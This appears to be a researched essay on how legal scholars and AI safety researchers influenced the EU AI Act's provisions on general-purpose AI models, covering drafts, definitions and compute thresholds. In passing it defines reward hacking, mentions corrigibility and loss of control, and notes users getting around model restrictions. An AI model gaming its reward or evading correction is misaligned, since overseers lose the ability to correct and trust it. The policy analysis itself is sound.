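# How European Legal Scholars and AI Safety Researchers Shaped the EU's Rules for General-Purpose AI

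## The AI Act and the groups of experts around it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles deal with AI systems in particular uses, such as sorting job applications, with heavier duties for riskier uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. It puts duties on providers, the companies or bodies that develop a model and place it on the EU market. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find.

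The Act states these duties briefly, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, organised the drafting of the Code and supervises the providers. Legal scholars, AI safety researchers, civil society groups and companies all supplied ideas for these texts, but they did not all mean the same thing by "risk".

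### How the EU made the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal for a law of this kind. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, and the elected European Parliament each adopt a position on it. Representatives of all three institutions settle the differences in closed negotiations called trilogues, and Parliament and Council then vote on the result. Because the AI Act is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. Ruschemeier and Bareis's *Searching for Harmonised Rules* notes that the Act's articles are binding, while the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede them, only guide interpretation. This distinction matters whenever someone claims to have got an idea into the Act.

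The legislative dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. The June 2023 vote count comes from an October 2023 version of the Parliament's page. The dates for the Code and the GPAI duties come from Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026).

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
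| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position (its "general approach") |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions |
| June to December 2023 | Trilogues |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal after three days of talks |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
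| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of GPAI providers start to apply |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves an amending law that moves the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers begin |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. The Commission's proposal had sorted AI by use, and, as *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out, a model with no specific purpose has no obvious place in such a scheme. The negotiators therefore had to write rules for GPAI models when the law was already halfway through the procedure. In October 2023, after four months of trilogues, Dragoș Tudorache, who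 co-led the file in Parliament with Brando Benifei, told Euronews (2023) that "we need to find technical criteria" to decide which models the rules should cover, and that the negotiators were still working on them. Political scientists expect lawmakers to seek out experts when they know they must set a threshold but don't know where to set it.

### What makes a group an epistemic community

Groups of experts like these are usually called "epistemic communities". Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, and they agree on what causes the problem and therefore on which policies would help. They also share their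 own tests for what counts as valid knowledge, and pursue a common policy project that they believe will make people better off.

In Haas's account, such a network begins to gain influence when officials face a problem whose consequences they cannot estimate. Raw data do not help them, so they ask specialists for an interpretation. That interpretation rules out some options, makes others look natural, and can even change what a government thinks its own interests are. If members of the network then take posts inside administrations, their influence can outlast the uncertainty that led officials to consult them.

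Haas distinguished epistemic communities from other groups that advise governments. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would keep arguing. Members of a profession share methods and knowledge but not a political aim. For example, economists form a profession, and the Keynesians among them may form an epistemic community. A bureaucracy works largely to preserve its mission and budget. In whaling politics, the whale biologists were the epistemic community, the industry's managers were an interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition.

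These are ideal types, and Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, prefers to treat being an epistemic community as a matter of degree. She hypothesizes that the more internally cohesive a community is, the more influence it will have. She also reports Anthony Zito's finding from EU acid rain policy that experts can enter the Union's policymaking at many points, but their ideas can be blocked at about as many. Haas wanted the term to explain political influence, not to praise the experts, and he wrote that epistemic communities "do not necessarily generate truth".

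### Three ways of reasoning about risk

If an employer uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, a European product-safety lawyer looks first at the intended purpose, recruitment. The purpose determines which hazards are foreseeable, the hazards determine the legal requirements, and technical standards turn those requirements into something an engineer can check. Someone checks that the product meets the requirements before it goes on sale, and public authorities monitor the market afterwards. The EU regulates toys and medical devices this way, under a common scheme called the New Legislative Framework.

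The Act's rules for high-risk systems copy that scheme closely. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) describe its central device, the "presumption of conformity", under which a provider who follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement behind it. They also identify a weakness. Because the framework assumes that a product has a specific purpose, powerful general-purpose models risked falling outside it altogether.

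The typical institutions are the Commission's internal market department, which publishes the "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes the AI standards. Mazzini and Scalzo are typical authors, and Lewis and colleagues cite their 2023 paper when tracing the Act's origins to product law. Haas's label fits this group badly. Its members share methods and a body of knowledge, which makes them a profession, and those who work for the Commission are also a bureaucracy. The standards committees are less neutral than their technical character suggests, since large multinationals supply most of the participants, and civil society groups, small firms and academics struggle to keep up.

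A fundamental-rights lawyer would start from the rejected applicant and ask whether she holds a right, whether the ranking interferes with it, and whether anyone can justify the interference. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a limit on a right only if the law provides for it and it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Whether a limit meets these conditions depends on the person and the setting, so no test of the model in isolation can settle it. An applicant whom the system treated unlawfully still has a complaint even if the system's average error rate is low.

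Rights lawyers also have a practical reason to want detailed legislation. The Charter binds the EU institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law, but it applies unevenly to private companies. Direct effect lets an individual rely on a provision in court, and by Lewis and colleagues' count, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the direct effect of only four Charter provisions. It accepted direct effect for three, including the right to non-discrimination, and refused it for the workers' right to information and consultation. An applicant who alleges discrimination can therefore invoke the Charter against a private employer, but employees who complain that nobody consulted them about the ranking tool need some other law.

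Gstrein and colleagues name the campaign network European Digital Rights and the scholars Mantelero, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius among those who pressed legislators to pay more attention to rights in a product-safety law. Ruschemeier and Bareis, who hold similar views, still describe the final Act as "mostly a product safety regime with additional references to fundamental rights". AI ethics researchers, who study harms that existing systems already cause, are allies of this group. The AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and others published a brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI, and more than 50 institutions and individuals signed it.

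This group is partly an epistemic community. Its members share values and a policy project, and they test claims against statutes and judgments. The lawyers rely on computer scientists and ethics researchers for claims about how a model causes harm. The campaign groups among the members look more like what Cross calls advocacy networks, which are based more on shared values than on expertise.

AI safety researchers start with the model, before any employer has bought it. They want to know what it can do, what the worst result would be, and whether anyone would notice in time. They pay little attention to how a model ranks job applicants, and worry instead that the same model could help somebody build a weapon or that people could lose control of it. To address these risks, the field uses model evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do, and safety frameworks,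 in which a company writes down which safeguards it will require at each level of model risk.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper turned the philosophical concern into technical problems such as reward hacking (a system earning its reward in a way its designers did not want) and scalable oversight (supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors). Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back further, to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, and notes that this idea of risk differs from others in locating the danger in the machine, regardless of how people use it.

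In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want attention to shift from the "maximum possible negative consequences" of AI to the social and technical conditions in which people build and use it. Their objection is strong when the worst case is speculative. But providers release general-purpose models before anyone knows all their uses, so if a model has dangerous abilities from the start, an assessment that waits for a specific use will come late. Neither the product-safety lawyer's method nor the rights lawyer's easily solves this problem.

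The Future of Life Institute, where Risto Uuk heads European policy and research, is typical of this group, as are the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI and the Institute for Law & AI. The last three are listed among the civil society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but so are the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, so being listed is not a reliable sign that an organisation belongs to the AI safety community.

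Some lawyers work on AI safety, including those at the Institute for Law & AI and Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar who has worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The lawyer who writes *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher* spent the spring of 2025 urging technical researchers to answer an AI Office consultation on GPAI models, arguing that AI safety perspectives were "seriously underrepresented". Outsiders, however, tend to see AI safety as overrepresented. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising earlier fieldwork, refers to the "outsized policy sway of a relatively small group". Both views could be right if a few people have good access and the wider field rarely writes to Brussels.

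That fieldwork is by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that the people involved form one epistemic community. They define such a community by common values and common methods of producing knowledge, which is a looser definition than Haas's. By his stricter test, the group has the shared values, causal beliefs, internal standards of validity and policy project, but its recognised expertise is in doubt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that built its own intellectual world instead of relying on universities, and so gave up some of their strengths. But Haas's account requires recognition by officials, and Ahmed and colleagues report that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to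 turn to this community. It fits the label best of the three groups, though its boundary is still open to argument. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) had applied Haas's concept to AI researchers in general, while noting doubts about how coherent they were on military AI.

### Money, and the companies

Critics attribute some of the AI safety community's cohesion to its funding. *Whose Safety?* (2026) lists "overlapping funding networks" among the things that bind the community, and repeats an argument by Gebru and Torres that its intellectual roots connect to eugenics. Much of the money has come through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and prioritises existential risk. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX spread grants across the field in 2022, before the exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.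 In *Democratising Risk*, Luke Kemp's co-author recalls losing friends and collaborators over a paper that criticised existential-risk research. One quarrel was about whether effective altruist funders would turn against the authors and their institutions.

That is one person's recollection, and it concerns an academic field, not a statute. Nothing in these accounts shows that a funder chose a clause of the Act. But the funding ties weaken the evidence for an epistemic community, because Haas took collaboration across borders as a strong sign of one where no material interest binds the collaborators. Five organisations that share a funder and make the same recommendation may amount to fewer than five independent opinions.

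The companies are interest groups in Haas's sense, and Ruschemeier and Bareis say they lobbied aggressively in the last phase of the negotiations. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, a 2026 study by Oleart and Flores Moleón describes the companies as both subject to the rules and helping to implement them. The companies also employ AI safety researchers, so someone employed by an interest group can also belong to an epistemic community because they share its beliefs.

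### How to judge influence

Parliament researchers Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) write in *AI Act implementation timeline* that the Act regulates AI systems "according to the risks they pose" and GPAI models "according to their capabilities". This description contains two of these styles of reasoning. Attributing the capabilities criterion to AI safety researchers would require evidence that meets Haas's strict standard. A study must establish who belongs to the group and what they believed beforehand, trace what they did, show their effect on decision makers at particular moments, identify the credible alternatives that were dropped, and test other explanations.

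The best evidence of influence is a record that connects a proposal to the text that adopted it. Recital 27 of the Act, for example, cites the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI as the source of its seven principles. The guidelines' effect may still be small, because Ruschemeier and Bareis find strikingly little of them in the binding articles.

Accounts from participants need to be read with more care. Uuk writes that the Future of Life Institute "and other stakeholders" warned in the August 2021 consultation that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI. A dated submission can prove that the institute raised the point early, but not that it persuaded anyone, and the other stakeholders may deserve the credit. Uuk's author biography says he "contributed to shaping" the GPAI provisions, but he has an interest in that claim.

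Closely matching text is weaker evidence than a documented link, since two texts can share a source. Recital 110 mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and "alignment" is a term of art in AI safety. The lawyer behind *Musings* guessed that the Future of Life Institute had pushed for it. But the recital credits "international approaches", and the same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments and the EU endorsed at the British AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, about five weeks before the political deal. The declaration is the likelier immediate source, though the institute may have helped get the phrase into the declaration.

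Similar wording is the weakest evidence that the AI safety field influenced the Act. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* links the term "systemic risk" to AI safety, but the EU had already used that term in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that "safety" meant the safety of persons in the April 2021 draft and had come to mean something closer to the AI safety field's concern by December 2023. However, its source for the later wording is a Parliament press release about the deal, which is poor evidence of what a statute means.

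Influence on the trilogues is harder to trace because they left no public record. Parliament's summary gives the months of the negotiations and their outcome, but not who proposed what. After the December 2023 deal, the law firm Gibson Dunn, in *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), had to advise clients on an agreement whose final wording was not yet public. For the months in which the GPAI chapter took shape, the evidence consists of drafts from before and after, press interviews, and the memories of people involved in the negotiations or close to them. Comparing drafts can show when a change was made to within a few weeks, but not who asked for it.

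## How general-purpose models became a subject of the law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal set the duties for an AI system according to its "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants had to meet the duties for high-risk systems, but a company that sold a language model with no particular use in mind did not. Its customers could not easily take over those duties, because some had to be carried out before the model was trained.

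### The trouble with intended purpose

Claire Boine, then a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Ottawa, and David Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University, analysed this problem while the trilogues were under way. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) begins with ordinary products to show how legal requirements can depend on intended use. A manufacturer of geotextiles, the fabrics that reinforce or drain soil, follows one European standard if the fabric will go under a road and another if it will go into a dam. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres too tall for the competitions the buyer had in mind, though most buyers would not have cared. Under the Commission's proposal, the intended purpose likewise determined whether an AI system was high-risk, how the provider had to test it, how accurate it had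 to be, and how long its logs had to be kept.

This works only if the purpose is known before the system is built. The proposal required providers to reduce foreseeable risks through design, and to train on data that suited the people on whom the system would be used. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the proposal, and could not know whether a customer would use it to write advertisements or to mark exams. Even a willing provider of a general-purpose system could not have complied in advance, because it could not choose data to represent an unknown population or prepare for so many possible uses.

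Customers would also have struggled to comply. A school or local authority using such a system for a high-risk task would have needed the training data, to check whether they represented its own population, and enough knowledge of the model to write the technical documentation. It would usually also have had to fine-tune the model by training it further on data from its own setting. Boine and Rolnick thought that customers might ignore the law, avoid general-purpose systems for high-risk uses, or do this expensive work, for which few public bodies had the money or staff.

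Boine and Rolnick also explain how legislators came to write such a law. In the years before the proposal, much of the public debate about AI concerned statistical tools built for a single task. The best known was COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending and that the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 to be biased against Black defendants. Boine and Rolnick argue that such tools led the drafters to assume that harm depends on a high-stakes setting, falls on individuals, and comes from bad data. They give a counterexample to each assumption. ChatGPT falsely accused an American radio host of embezzlement, though it was not deployed in a high-stakes setting. Fake accounts and generated content can polarise a whole society. Researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model to find 40,000 possible chemical weapons, though nothing was wrong with its data.

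The drug-discovery model is an odd example for their argument because it is a narrow tool with a clear intended purpose. It shows that a use-based law can miss a dangerous capability, but not that the danger comes from generality.

Like Boine and Rolnick, the big companies thought that the high-risk rules did not fit general-purpose systems. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests. In July 2022 Google told the Commission that some of the high-risk rules "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Microsoft wrote to the Council that nobody could comply with the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose, and saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI at all. But while Boine and Rolnick wanted rules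 that did fit, the companies wanted the duties to stay with whoever adapted the system to a high-risk task.

### The drafts, 2021 to 2023

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that a recital in the proposal said that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with the providers of finished systems. Council minutes that Schyns obtained show that the Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated". The Future of Life Institute warned of the gap in August 2021, and the Council took it up three months later.

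The presidency of the Council rotates among the member states every six months, and the state that holds it drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia went first, and accounts of how its draft treated general-purpose AI conflict. Uuk writes that Slovenia suggested general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that Slovenia "explicitly excluded" general-purpose AI, and Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes the draft the same way.

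The documents support part of each account. The Council of the EU announced a new title for AI with many purposes in a progress report of 22 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), and included it in a compromise text of the same name on 29 November. The new title treated general-purpose systems separately by exempting them. Under its Article 52a, putting such a system on the market did not by itself bring the system under the Act, and a recital explained that the system had no intended purpose in the legal sense. The exemption ended once somebody gave the system a regulated purpose, and whoever sold or used it for that purpose became its provider, with a provider's duties. Slovenia therefore exempted the makers of general-purpose systems and left the duties to their customers, who, by Boine and Rolnick's argument, could hardly fulfil them.

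France reversed this on 13 May 2022, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). If a general-purpose system might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, its provider now had to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, information for users, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements still referred to an intended purpose, so the drafters added an instruction to read the phrase as any possible high-risk use. This fixed the wording, but in practice a provider would have had to manage the risks of recruitment, border control and exam marking all at once.

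The French text exempted small and medium-sized firms, as well as any provider that excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected companies simply to write such an exclusion into their terms. They do not discuss a condition in the next paragraph of the draft, which required the exclusion to be in good faith and disallowed it if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. Almost every provider of a general-purpose system has some reason to think so, and a regulator could have rejected nearly all exclusions or accepted them all, depending on how strictly it applied this wording.

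According to the Council's minutes of 17 May 2022, some member states welcomed the French text and others wanted general-purpose AI left out entirely. In September the American government warned the Czech presidency in a paper that risk-management duties for all providers of general-purpose AI would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. The same month the Council of the EU (2022) discussed a Czech draft that tailored the requirements further.

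The position ministers adopted on 6 December 2022 kept the obligations in principle but let the Commission decide later, through an implementing act, how they would apply. Earlier Czech drafts already contained this provision, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, so the release of ChatGPT a few days before the ministers' decision does not explain the postponement. Schyns suspects lobbying but concedes that its effect is hard to establish because of the Council's secrecy. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives a simpler explanation, which could also be true, that the implementing act avoided a clash between member states whose views were diverging.

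In Parliament, the Greens and the Left proposed to treat any system with indeterminate uses as high-risk. The conservative ECR group proposed the Slovenian exemption, including the phrase "by themselves only". Parliament's position of June 2023 adopted neither proposal and regulated "foundation models" instead. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford had used this term in 2021 for AI that is trained on broad data, "generally using self-supervision at scale", and can be adapted to many tasks. Parliament's definition also required that the model be "designed for generality of output".

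The provider of a foundation model would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, whatever the model was eventually used for. It would also have had to achieve "appropriate levels" of properties including predictability, interpretability and corrigibility. Corrigibility, a term from AI safety research, means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Boine and Rolnick preferred this text to the earlier ones but thought parts of it were unachievable. They wrote that nobody could make a general-purpose system predictable, because nobody can test every input in every context or trace how the network turns an input into an output. They added that requiring companies to report their own risks would slow down those that did so candidly.

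### Who wanted rules for models, and why

The people who supported regulating the model itself disagreed about what was wrong with it. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and others published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI. They wanted the category to cover more than chatbots and large language models, and they did not want developers to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, which is roughly what the French exclusion clause allowed. They were concerned about harms that begin in the model, such as bias from its training data, and that a customer cannot fix.

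Others were concerned about the most powerful models. Boine and Rolnick cite warnings in 2023 from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that such systems might soon pose catastrophic risks, a view that Meta rejected. The best-known warning, a one-sentence statement from May 2023, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It proposed nothing about the AI Act, so it shows that its signers were alarmed but not that they supported any European rule. Boine and Rolnick's own recommendations were more modest. They wanted providers to publicly disclose the manual fixes they make when users get around a model's restrictions, and they proposed an incident database and a channel for whistleblowers.

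Modest duties for a broad category of models would have met many of the brief's demands, while people worried about catastrophe needed heavy duties for only a narrow category. The final Act has some of both, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with systemic risk, which it presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. No one has shown that any of these statements led to this arrangement.

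Before the fourth trilogue, a note from the presidency of the Council of the EU listed possible "landing zones" on foundation models but contained no draft wording. In early December, after France, Germany and Italy had objected to binding rules for such models, the negotiators had a nearly final definition in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). Its header refers to an earlier "Commission compromise proposal", so the Commission probably wrote at least one version. The draft kept Parliament's focus on models and returned to the Council's term, "general-purpose AI". It no longer mentioned corrigibility among providers' duties.

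### What Article 3(63) covers

Article 3(63) of the final Act defines a general-purpose AI model in one long sentence, and most of its phrases settle a question the drafts had left open.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model begins with "an AI model", a term the Act never defines. The next clause covers models trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Such models learn by predicting parts of the data that the training procedure hides from them, such as the next word of a text. The clause starts with "including", so this kind of training is an example and not a condition.

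EU drafters gave a legal name, "general-purpose AI", to a category that computer scientists had already described. Their definition shares the phrase "self-supervision at scale" with the Stanford definition of a foundation model, and the phrase is too distinctive for this to be a likely coincidence. There is no record of who brought it to Brussels. Kristina Khutsishvili, writing for Tech Policy Press, calls general-purpose AI a legal construct that did not come from the AI research community, but she is right only about the label. She recalls a talk in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the term for something much more ambitious, a model that could quickly learn high-quality behaviour in any task environment.

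The model must display "significant generality". The article does not define how much generality is significant, but under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display" it. The December draft used the more cautious wording "can display". It would also have let the Commission update the technical elements of the definition, but the final recital omits this provision.

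The model must also be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This phrase removed the developer's intent from the test. The May 2022 text defined a general-purpose system as one the provider "intended" for generally applicable functions, and the June 2023 text defined a foundation model as one "designed" for generality. Under Article 3(63), a company that meant to build a translation tool has a general-purpose model if the result also writes code and answers legal questions. The Slovenian recital had also referred to what a system was "able to" do, but it gave image recognition as an example, which today would count as a single task. The article leaves open how to count tasks and how well a model must perform them.

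The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers free downloads as well as paid access through a company's servers. The model must be one that others can integrate "into a variety of downstream systems or applications". Almost any published model meets this condition, so it will rarely decide a case. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The definition in the December draft did not have this exception.

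### Where a model ends and a system begins

Article 3(63) applies to models, while the high-risk rules apply to systems. The December draft separately defined a general-purpose AI system as a system that builds on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model, the model's developer has the model duties and the company selling the tool has the high-risk duties.

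The earlier drafts did not make this distinction between models and systems. The French text applied to a general-purpose system even if its provider sold it "as a pre-trained model", which made a model one form in which a system could reach the market. Parliament defined a foundation model as "an AI system model", apparently without settling whether it was a model or a system.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) looked for settled definitions of these terms and found none. The researchers screened 896 academic papers, found 37 relevant, and read more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which defined a model only by its place in a system. Most of the official definitions go back to work by the OECD, whose successive versions,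 in their view, made the confusion worse. The meaning of "model" has also changed, because a model used to represent something, such as the weather, and it is hard to say what a chatbot represents.

Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. This distinction suits engineers, who want to know which component produces a behaviour and where to fix it. Lawyers have to decide who is responsible for the result, so they need to distinguish what one company put on the market from what the next company added. The two distinctions often coincide, but they can differ when a provider offers its model only through its own servers, behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests. An engineer would treat the filter as outside the model, but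 a lawyer may have to treat it as part of what the provider supplies, because leaving it out would misstate how risky the product is.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it has mattered in real disputes. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an application that produced obscene material, but not the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components of the application had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Those measures changed the service, but the data may well have affected the model. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, argued that its algorithm was separate from its database of faces and therefore neutral. Sun and colleagues concede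 that differences in privacy law mostly explain why the company could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU.

### A protein model that may fall outside

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to ESM3, a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or a description of its function, and the model fills in the rest. EvolutionaryScale made versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a 1.4-billion-parameter version, but users can reach the larger ones only through the company's servers, which filter requests for safety.

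Under the Act alone, it is uncertain whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. It learned by predicting hidden parts of its data, and even the smallest version has more than a billion parameters, so it meets the measure in Recital 98. Other software can easily build on it. It generates new sequences, predicts structures, finds sequences to fit a given structure, labels functions and improves designs step by step. A biologist would probably call these distinct tasks, but a judge might see them as five variants of one task, protein design. Recital 99 gives flexible generation of text, audio, images or video as its typical example, which suggests that the legislators had broader models in mind.

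The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are much less favourable to including ESM3 among general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues report that the guidelines set an "indicative criterion" under which a model must be trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives two reasons for the language requirement. Models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other modality gives such a wide range of capabilities. The guidelines list models for chess, weather or physical systems as out of scope. ESM3 neither takes in nor produces human language in the ordinary sense, so it fails the language requirement whatever its size.

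Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version passes easily on compute, with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure is hard to reconcile with the others they give. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token (unit of data) the model processes. For 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well under the Commission's figure of 10^23, and the developers would have had to go through the data about fifteen times to reach it. For the 98-billion-parameter version, the same rule gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP in one pass and roughly 1.07 × 10^24 in a little over two, so the published figure very likely belongs to the largest model.

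If so, the version that anyone can download fails both parts of the test. Qureshi and colleagues propose, as one remedy, dropping or loosening the language requirement. That would bring in the 98-billion-parameter version, which already has safety filters, but leave out the open one that worries them most. The open version's exclusion also shows how far the guidelines have moved from the recital. By the same rule of thumb, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

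The guidelines do not bind the courts. They call for case-by-case assessment and acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission may also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk, and the criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider. But it can designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot designate a dangerous model that is not general-purpose. The high-risk rules do not clearly cover such a model either, since the uses listed in the original proposal, such as recruitment, policing and migration, did not include biological design.

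How much this matters depends on how dangerous ESM3 is, which is still unsettled. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They call these judgements subjective and ran no experiments. Peppin and colleagues, whom they cite, think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. The legal gap exists either way, and it would also leave out a more capable successor. Qureshi and colleagues would like the Commission to read "generality" broadly, designate ESM3, and revise its guidelines to match. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a risky model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be more robust, but it would mean reopening the law.

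## The training-compute threshold

The Commission uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the stricter tier, for models with systemic risk. Both thresholds refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can estimate this total from its plans, before there is a model to test.

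*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why total training compute might also indicate danger. Heim and Koessler both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford organisation from the AI safety community. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's prediction error falls regularly as training compute grows. Lower error tends to go with greater abilities, which tend to go with greater risk because malicious users can do more with an able model and more people come to rely on it. All three links are loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute only "a very crude proxy for risk". They propose using it to select models for closer examination, then testing those models to decide which safeguards to require.

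### Where the number came from

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the idea to the "Center for AI Governance", presumably GovAI. Its only support for this is a footnote to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a paper about how much compute AI systems have used, not how to regulate them.

There is better evidence for GovAI's role in a paper from July 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for "frontier AI", meaning foundation models that could be capable enough to severely threaten public safety. Markus Anderljung, one of the two corresponding authors, worked at GovAI, and others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities. The paper gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold above which a model might have such capabilities, but described its own definition as too imprecise for a regulation.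 A year later, Heim and Koessler listed earlier proposals for compute thresholds, and none was older than this paper. However, they were Anderljung's colleagues and would have known GovAI's work best.

The European Parliament had already included a similar idea in its position of 14 June 2023, about three weeks before the paper appeared. Under that position, the planned AI Office would set and regularly revise the levels above which training a foundation model would count as a "large training run". The position gave no number and attached no duties to crossing one. The published paper therefore can't be the source of the general idea, although its authors had discussed a draft at a workshop and that draft may have circulated. The paper added a number and a reason to attach duties to it.

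One documented link between the July paper and the Brussels debate is a set of recommendations for the trilogues, published in October 2023 by Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on policy for catastrophic risks. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) recommended that the Act define frontier models as those that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", wording from the abstract of the July paper, which Bas cites in a footnote. Bas suggested a much lower threshold, 10^24 FLOP, which seven existing models exceeded, and wanted public authorities to set it rather than the Act.

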